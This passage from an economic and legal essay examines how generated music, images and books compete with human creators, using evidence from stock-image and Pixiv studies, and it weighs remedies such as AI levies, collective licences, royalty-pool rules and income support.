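The forecast depends on generated music becoming very popular very quickly. When CISAC published the study, it said it expected generated music to bring in about 20% of streaming services' revenue by 2028, and about 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which supply background tracks for films and advertisements. Generated music would need to grow 40-fold in about two years to reach 20% of plays from Apple's 0.5%, or almost sevenfold from the top of Deezer's range, and most of Deezer's plays of generated music were fake. The forecast for libraries is easier to believe, since someone who needs thirty seconds of piano for an advertisement usually doesn't care who wrote it.

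CISAC later reported that collecting societies' worldwide collections rose nearly 7% in 2024, to about €14 billion. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because most of the growth in generated uploads came after 2024. Collections can also rise while creators lose money to AI, if collections would otherwise have risen faster. The play figures are a better test, and so far they suggest that the forecast for streaming was much too high.

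### A stock-image site that admitted generated pictures

Adobe Stock's collection of generated images grew from 8.5 million in May 2023 to 313 million in April 2025, when it also had 342 million photographs, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). The count comes from Robert Kneschke, the photographer who sued LAION. Like the music figures, these numbers measure what people upload, not what customers want.

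The best evidence on sales comes from *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), the study of an art platform that Peukert's report described. The platform is one of the largest sellers of stock images, which are ready-made pictures for articles, websites and advertisements. In December 2022 it announced that artists could sell generated images if they labelled them, but not generated images featuring real brands. Goldberg and Lam compared the changes in two groups of searches, as the freelance studies did with their groups. One group was 1,445 search terms such as "tennis ball", where generated images could compete, and the other was 395 brand names such as Starbucks, where they couldn't.

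Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives the latest estimates.

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | Up 136% | Down 15% |
| Active artists | Up 47% | Down 29% |
| Sales | Up 82% | Down 28% |

If the site would otherwise have sold 100 human-made images, these estimates imply that it sold 72 human-made images and about 110 generated ones. Of every 100 generated images sold, about 25 therefore replaced sales of human-made images, and the other 75 were additional sales. The calculation is rough because the estimates average over many search terms. Still, it suggests less business stealing than Reimers and Waldfogel's model of e-books, which implies a rate of 43 in every 100, and it comes from a market where researchers could observe a comparison group.

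Unlike music streaming, this site pays artists for each licence, giving them 33% of the net price. On a plan that costs $30 a month for ten images, an artist gets about $1 for each image a customer licenses. Generated images that nobody licenses don't reduce that payment, so the fall in sales of human-made images must have another cause, such as customers choosing generated images, struggling to find human-made ones, or having fewer new human-made ones to choose from.

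Some of the fall came from artists uploading less. With 15% fewer human-made images on offer, sales should fall by roughly 15% even if each image sold as well as before. The rest of the drop implies that each image sold about 15% less often. In the 2025 version of the study, uploads of human-made images had already fallen by about 14% in the six months after the announcement, before the new policy took effect. Artists were probably responding to the announcement, perhaps because they expected to lose sales or disliked the policy.

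The 29% fall in active artists is a fall in the number of people making images without AI. It would include artists who switched entirely to AI as well as those who left, and the figures don't separate the two groups.

In the 2025 estimates, sales of human-made images fell by about 38% for search terms that already had more images than average and by about 23% for the others. This fits Judge Chhabria's view that creators are most exposed where many works could meet the same demand. Artists who photograph people were somewhat more likely to stay in the market, possibly because the site requires signed permission from anyone recognisable, which a photographer can get more easily than someone using a generator. The remaining sales of human-made images became concentrated among fewer artists.

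### What image buyers gained

Customers bought many more images at unchanged prices, which is good evidence that many found images they preferred. The site displayed AI labels, so these customers, unlike the readers of the Amazon novels, could tell which images were AI-generated. Labels may help people who want human work, but they evidently don't stop others from buying generated work.

The average quality of new images rose by 10%. Among images made without AI, it rose by 2%, which suggests that weaker human artists were the most likely to stop. Quality here means a computer model's estimate of how likely an image is to sell, based on what customers bought before AI-generated images arrived, so it is a poor measure of originality.

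The evidence on variety is less encouraging. Goldberg and Lam converted each image into a list of numbers describing its content, then measured how widely the images for each search term were spread. The spread rose by about 6% overall but fell by about 4% among human-made images. Customers who wanted only human work therefore had fewer and more similar new pictures to choose from. According to the 2026 summary, generated images cluster heavily around certain characteristics, which may limit their value, while human artists have moved into niches.

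The study has other limits. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold but not how often or exactly when, so they assumed that any sale came in an image's first month. That is reasonable for a site where 73% of images never sell and customers want pictures nobody else has used, but it leaves out what artists earn from older work. Artists might also have switched from photographing tennis balls to photographing Starbucks cafés, which would make the difference between the two groups look too large. Another comparison, designed to reduce this problem, gave similar results.

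Even with those limits, measured sales are a better guide than the industry's forecast. *The Silent Collapse*, from CEPIC, a trade association for picture agencies, estimates that generators could cost stock photography $232 million to $698 million a year. That estimate depends on an assumption that generators displace 5–15% of demand in a market worth about $4.6 billion. The 28% fall in sales on the site Goldberg and Lam studied is larger than the top of CEPIC's range. But the site's total sales rose, so an agency that also sells generated images could do well while its photographers lose income.

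### Illustrators on Pixiv

Pixiv, a Japanese site, offers a way to check whether artists stop because of competition or only because they dislike AI. It is the world's largest platform for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. Viewing the pictures is free, and illustrators use them to attract paying subscribers and commissions. On 3 October 2022, the American company Anlatan released NovelAI, an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November, AI-generated work made up about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics, because the generator had trouble keeping a character consistent from one panel to the next.

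Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, compared illustrators with comic artists before and after the launch. They focused on existing creators who didn't use AI (fewer than 0.5% had adopted it). The illustrators uploaded 10.1% less than they would have if they had followed the comic artists' trend. Those who linked to a site where they sold their work cut back by 14.3%.

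Illustrations also attracted fewer bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures they like. Both uploads and bookmarks fell most for illustrators who drew characters from series that had attracted a lot of generated art. General anger about AI would be a weaker explanation for why illustrators' response depended on how many generated pictures of a particular series, such as Pokémon, appeared. The pattern is therefore fairly good evidence of competition for attention, though artists may also have been angriest where generated pictures were most common.

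Kim and colleagues found that the illustrators most exposed to generated art changed what they drew as well as how much. They avoided subjects popular with AI users and spread their work over more series, so someone who had drawn only Pokémon might start drawing Naruto too. The most prolific 1% of creators cut their uploads disproportionately, so studies of leading artists alone could overstate the average effect. Uploads and bookmarks don't measure income, since an illustrator with loyal subscribers could post less without earning less. But new illustrators need viewers before they can find subscribers, so a fall in bookmarks may reduce their income later.

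## Remedies that do not depend on finding a copy

An illustrator on Pixiv who loses viewers to generated pictures has no copyright claim against pictures that copy none of hers. American musicians had a similar problem in the 1930s. They had lost work in cinemas and on the radio to recordings, but the Copyright Act of 1909 gave rights over recordings to the composers of the music, not its players. The musicians eventually won payment by refusing to record.

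### The musicians' recording ban

James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, claimed that recording was ruining the jobs of 60% of the union's members, according to Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening*. He ordered them to stop making records from 1 August 1942, though they could still play live on the radio. Record companies had stockpiled recordings, and they tried using musicians in Cuba and Mexico, according to a history by the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), which grew out of the dispute. Decca gave in after 13 months, and most other companies had followed by June 1944. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November, when the ban ended, according to University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942*.

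The companies agreed to pay into a fund that the union controlled. The Music Performance Trust Fund puts the rate at 2.5% of gross sales, while worldhistory.us describes a fixed fee of a quarter of a cent to two cents a record. By 1947 the fund had collected $4.5 million, which union branches across the United States and Canada spent on free public concerts. A violinist who had lost her cinema orchestra job could be paid to play at these concerts even if she had never made a record, and nobody had to show which recording had replaced her.

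The sums were modest. The union had about 136,000 members, according to Defrancesco's article on the strike, so $4.5 million came to about $33 per member over some four years. Congress then made the arrangement illegal with the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which barred most payments from employers to unions. The musicians struck for another 11 months in 1948 before the companies agreed to pay an independent trust.

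Novelists would have less leverage in a strike than musicians had. Record companies needed musicians for every new recording, but a developer that already has a million novels could keep generating romances even if every novelist stopped writing. Self-employed authors who agree to boycott a buyer may also break American antitrust law, which exempts unions of employees.

### What a win on dilution would deliver

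A court win for authors would help fewer people than the musicians' fund did. If a judge accepts the dilution theory, weighs the other factors and rejects a developer's fair use defence, the developer is liable for copying the books. The copyright owners can then claim damages, ask for an order against further copying or sell the developer a licence. These remedies address the copying rather than the lost sales.

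The usual minimum of $750 in statutory damages would cover less than four years of the first romance writer's $200 yearly loss. The second would receive nothing, and both would keep losing readers if the developer bought licences and kept the same generator.

A ruling could still change what developers do. Minimum damages on a million registered books would be $750 million, a strong reason to settle or retrain on permitted text. An owner who can refuse a licence can also bargain over outputs, for example by insisting that the generator not write whole novels. A large publisher might win such a term, but a single midlist author probably couldn't.

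The alternatives start from other ideas of the harm.

| Remedy | What it treats as the harm | Who pays | Who receives | Does it reach an author nobody copied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court win on dilution | Unlicensed copying | The developer sued | Owners of the copied works | No |
| Compulsory or collective licence | Unpaid use in training | Developers | Rights holders, through a collecting body | Only if the body divides the money broadly |
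| Levy on generators | Competition from outputs | Developers, and probably their customers | Creators or cultural funds | It can |
| Labels, upload limits, royalty-pool rules | Confusion, crowding and diluted royalties | Sellers of generated works, and the platforms | Human creators in that market | Yes |
| Taxation and income support | Lost income | Taxpayers | Anyone who qualifies | Yes, even if she owns no copyright |

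### Device levies and library loans

European countries have long collected money for losses that nobody can trace to a particular victim. When people copied records at home, a songwriter couldn't find everyone who did it, and each copy cost her almost nothing. Many governments therefore allowed private copying and charged a levy on blank tapes, recorders and later digital devices. Collecting societies distribute the money.

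In *Win-Win*, the law professor Martin Senftleben (2025) draws on two rulings about these levies by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2010, the Court held that a country may charge the suppliers of copying equipment instead of the people who copy. In 2013, it considered an Austrian law that sent half of the levy money to social and cultural institutions. The Court allowed this, partly because nobody could calculate how much each author had lost to private copying. But the institutions had to benefit the people entitled to compensation and be open to foreigners.

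A levy can fail to cover the technology that causes the loss. A 1992 American law put a 2% charge on digital audio recorders, but an appeals court held in 1999 that the law didn't cover an early MP3 player. It also left out ordinary computers, which many people used to copy music.

Device levies still compensate for copies of protected works. Library lending involves no copying, but an author may lose a sale when someone borrows a book that the library bought. Some countries, including Britain and Germany, use public money to pay authors for these loans. Britain pays for each loan up to a yearly maximum per author, so bestselling writers can't take most of the budget.

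Library lending payments are a good precedent for compensating authors when readers lawfully use a substitute instead of buying their books. But libraries can record which books people borrow, whereas no record shows whose novel a reader would have bought if she hadn't chosen a generated romance.

### A levy on generators

Senftleben would make the provider of an AI generator pay if the generator's output "has the potential to serve as a substitute" for human work. Lawmakers would ask only whether the system can produce the kind of thing copyright would protect if a person had made it. No author would have to prove a lost sale. The charge could be a percentage of revenue or depend on the number of prompts or outputs. In return, developers could train on any work without permission.

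Since most outputs copy nothing, the levy needs another basis in copyright law. Senftleben suggests either treating it as late payment for the copying done in training or modeling it on the *domaine public payant*, an old idea that people who profit from out-of-copyright works should pay something to living authors. The German government included such a charge in a copyright bill in the 1960s, but the legislature dropped it. Under the bill, a publisher of *Pride and Prejudice* would have paid into a fund for living writers without having copied any of them.

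The basis for a levy matters when a generator is trained only on Jane Austen and other old books. Late payment for copying is a weak reason to charge the generator's owner, because nobody needed permission to copy Austen. A levy based on a right that belongs to living authors as a group would cover this generator. It would also address the romance writers' whole $200 loss, including the $160 that a generator trained on permitted text would have caused anyway.

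Josef Drexl, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, is the most explicit about authors whose works nobody used. According to heise's *Legal scholars*, he wants a flat-rate levy that would also pay these authors, because they face the same competition. Like Peukert, he points out that AI companies need a supply of new human work.

The idea entered EU politics in November 2026, when the German government proposed that AI providers pay for generating content in the EU that competes with human work. The justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, had said that they should owe payment whether or not anyone can recognise a particular work in the output. KIberblick's *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (2026) reports that the money would go only to rights holders who let developers train on their works free of charge. Those who refuse would have to negotiate their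 own licences.

This condition fits badly with a charge on competition. A romance novelist who keeps her book out of training loses as many readers to generated romances as one who offers it, but only the second would be paid. Under the German plan, outputs therefore determine when money is due, but only those who permit training receive it.

*Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), from the European think tank Open Future, ties its proposal more closely to training. Companies that sell access to models trained on publicly available content would pay a share of their EU revenue into one fund, wherever they had trained the models. Most of the money would go to creators and other rights holders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Libraries, archives and public broadcasters would get a fixed share. Rights holders could no longer opt out, but the scheme would not cover works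 behind a paywall. Open Future consulted the AI developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs, and Mistral had called for a content levy earlier in the year.

None of this is law. On 3 December 2026, thirteen EU countries asked the European Commission to consider a statutory right to payment for creators whose works AI developers use (Teraz.sk, *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov*, 2026). That wording would leave out an author whose work no developer used. For the second quarter of 2027, the Commission plans a legislative package that touches on copyright.

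A levy on the sale of model access would also miss some uses of AI models. The company in the Regency example uses its generator itself and sells only the novels, so it might have no revenue from model access to charge. Someone who downloads a free model and runs it at home pays no provider. KIberblick points out that officials would also have to decide what counts as competing content. Advertising text and pictures probably do, but it is unclear whether computer code does.

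### From revenue to payment

The payment to each creator depends on several shares that lawmakers would have to choose:

payment per creator = *R* × *t* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*) × *s* / *n*

where *R* is the revenue subject to the levy and *t* is the rate. Collecting societies keep a share *a* for their costs, and cultural funds and libraries then receive a share *f*. Individual creators get a share *s* of what is left, publishers and other owners get the rest, and *n* is the number of creators who qualify. The example below uses the musicians' rate of 2.5%, and all its other figures are invented.

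| Step | Assumption | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from generators in the EU | €10 billion | €10 billion |
| Levy | 2.5% | €250 million |
| Collecting societies' costs | 10% | €225 million |
| Cultural funds and libraries | 20% | €180 million |
| Share for individual creators | Half | €90 million |
| Equal payments | 1 million people | €90 each |

If lawmakers exempted three-quarters of the revenue because it came from coding, email and other uses that don't compete with creative work, each creator would get €22.50. Paying each creator €200 would require a rate of about 5.6% on the full revenue. AI-generated books could dilute the fund too. If another million people qualified by registering books they had generated, the €90 would fall to €45, so the collecting societies would need some way to check who wrote what.

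A levy at this rate would hardly reduce the number of generated works. If generating a novel costs $5, the levy adds at most 12.5 cents. Senftleben says lawmakers could in theory set the levy high enough to offset AI's lower production costs. But in the experiment with 28 trained writers, a human manuscript cost about $25,000 and the raw text of a generated one $81. Closing that gap would take a levy of more than 300 times the cost of generating the text, which would amount to a ban.

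The law professor Pamela Samuelson doubts that collective payment could work for billions of works. She expects administration to take much of the money and individual authors to receive little. She also fears that many national schemes together would make AI development too expensive, particularly for small companies. Senftleben replies that collecting societies could divide the money by genre or type of work, perhaps according to how often users' prompts mention each one, and pay it out with the sums they already distribute. That would keep costs down but wouldn't solve the problem of small payments, since €90 a year is too little to keep many people writing.

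Her worry about many national schemes is less serious if each country charges only the revenue earned there, because no revenue is then charged twice. Each scheme still adds paperwork, which weighs more on a small company. A charge on revenue can also hurt a company that makes little profit. A developer with €1 million in sales and €980,000 in costs makes a profit of €20,000, and a 2.5% levy of €25,000 would turn that into a loss. Lawmakers could exempt the first few million euros of revenue. Open Future would exempt research and the release of open-source models, but not their commercial supply.

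### Compulsory and collective licences

A compulsory licence lets a developer use protected works without permission if it pays a fee set by law. An Indian government committee proposed one in December 2025, after rejecting free use and voluntary licensing. Developers could train on any work to which they had lawful access, and owners couldn't opt out, according to Mondaq's *Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training*. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* describes a central body that would collect royalties linked to revenue, including for past training. Developers would owe nothing until they launched a commercial product, as Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025) reports.

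The legal scholar Scaria (2026), in *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?*, questions whether this royalty is really copyright. It does look much like a tax, because it depends on a company's revenue and hardly at all on which works the company copied. But it still treats the harm as unpaid use. On that principle, a developer that trained only on Austen's novels, which are out of copyright, would owe nothing, however many readers its romances took from living authors.

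Owners object to losing the right to refuse. Under such a rule, Thomson Reuters would have had to let Ross train on its headnotes for a fee, provided Ross had lawful access to them. In Australia, the government has considered statutory licences, extended collective licences and licensing quotas. In a letter to the prime minister, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative-industry groups, said these schemes would pay creators a minuscule fraction of what their works are worth and destroy the market for voluntary deals. The Coalition represents companies that can negotiate their own deals and so have the most to lose from a fixed price, while a poet whom no developer would approach might prefer one.

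With an ordinary collective licence, each owner chooses whether to join. ASCAP, an American society of songwriters and music publishers, lets a radio station pay one fee to play all its members' songs. An extended collective licence, which the Nordic countries have used for decades, also covers owners who haven't joined. If a society represents 60,000 of a country's 100,000 novelists, the law can extend its licence to the other 40,000 unless they opt out. Developers then get nearly complete coverage without tracing every author.

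Sag, in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, accepts that licensing can work for millions of rights, as ASCAP shows, but thinks that it "simply won't scale into the billions". He expects a market for valuable, concentrated sources such as Reddit, but not for most of the text developers need. His argument is strongest against individual licences. An extended licence partly solves the problem by covering authors who never signed anything, but it needs a society to represent each kind of work, and nobody represents the people who write most web pages. The Justice Department's concern that only a few companies could afford licences also applies mainly to individually negotiated deals, since a fee based on revenue costs a small company less.

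Licence money may not reach the person who did the work. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, describes the concern that licensing under EU law pays rights holders, who aren't necessarily the authors. The copywriter who sold her product descriptions to a kitchenware shop would get nothing if the shop licensed them. A guaranteed share for authors helps a novelist whose publisher controls the rights, but it would help the copywriter only if the law gave her a claim despite the sale.

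### Labels, upload limits and royalty pools

Some remedies change the market in which human and generated works compete. They can help a human author whether or not a developer copied her work, and they can apply to a generator trained on permitted text.

Labels help readers who want human work to find it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark generated output so that software can detect it, but a seller doesn't have to put a notice on the cover of a generated romance, because the Act's duty to inform the public covers only realistic fakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. Lawmakers could require labels on everything, but they would have to decide how much use of AI triggers one, and detection software can miss carefully disguised text. Labels also do little to deter buyers who don't mind generated work, as on the stock-image site where generated pictures sold well despite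 their labels.

Upload limits deal with crowding. In 2023 Amazon limited self-publishers to three new titles a day, or 1,095 a year. Bill Johns, who tries to add ten a week, is well below that limit. A company with one account would need about nine years to publish 10,000 romances, but it could open more accounts. A limit of one title a month would prevent Johns from publishing at his current pace, but it would also restrict a human novelist who writes thirty short romances a year. It would not affect the pen name that earned $1.7 million from eight books.

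Changing who shares a royalty pool is more precise. If generated tracks get 2% of plays, a streaming service could keep them available but divide the whole pool among human recordings, which would restore the $20,000 that human musicians lost from each $1 million. The rule would have to keep the pool at its full size, because a service that kept the 2% would have a reason to promote tracks it didn't have to pay for.

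Excluding generated tracks from royalties is easy to defend when the plays are fake and harder when they are real. A subscriber who listens only to generated sleep music would be paying musicians he never plays. Services would also have to decide whether a song still counts as human if the singer used a generator for the drums. They could reduce her payment in proportion to the generated part, but they would have to measure that part, and she would have a reason to hide it.

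### General taxation and income support

Income support could reach a copywriter who owns no copyright, as well as a call-centre worker who lost his job to AI. A government that funded this support from general taxation wouldn't have to decide which outputs compete with novels or who counts as an author. It also wouldn't single out one technology to pay for losses that competition often causes.

Supporters of a levy can argue that authors, unlike most other displaced workers, supplied the material developers used to build the generator. This is a good reason to pay the authors whose books developers used, but a weaker reason to pay the second romance writer, who contributed nothing to the generator and, like the call-centre worker, only lost income to it.

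Senftleben prefers funds run by collecting societies because politicians who control the money may favour some kinds of art or punish others. The risk is greatest for journalism, because journalists report on the politicians who would fund them. But collecting societies have their own interests. KIberblick notes that the head of one German society and another society, GEMA, had argued for payment on outputs before the government did, and that such societies deduct their costs from what they collect. Drexl suggests avoiding both problems for the press by having citizens pay a levy and vote each year on which publishers receive it. Journalists' pay would have to make up a minimum share of each publisher's costs.

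Income support protects people but doesn't necessarily produce any books. Ireland began a pilot in 2022 that paid 2,000 artists €325 a week, or €16,900 a year, to help them spend time on their work. At that rate, the €90 million in the levy example would support about 5,300 artists instead of giving a million people €90 each. The remaining people, roughly 995,000, would get nothing, including many who had lost readers to generated works. But each payment would be large enough to change how much a recipient writes, and it could go to a first-time novelist who has no sales yet.
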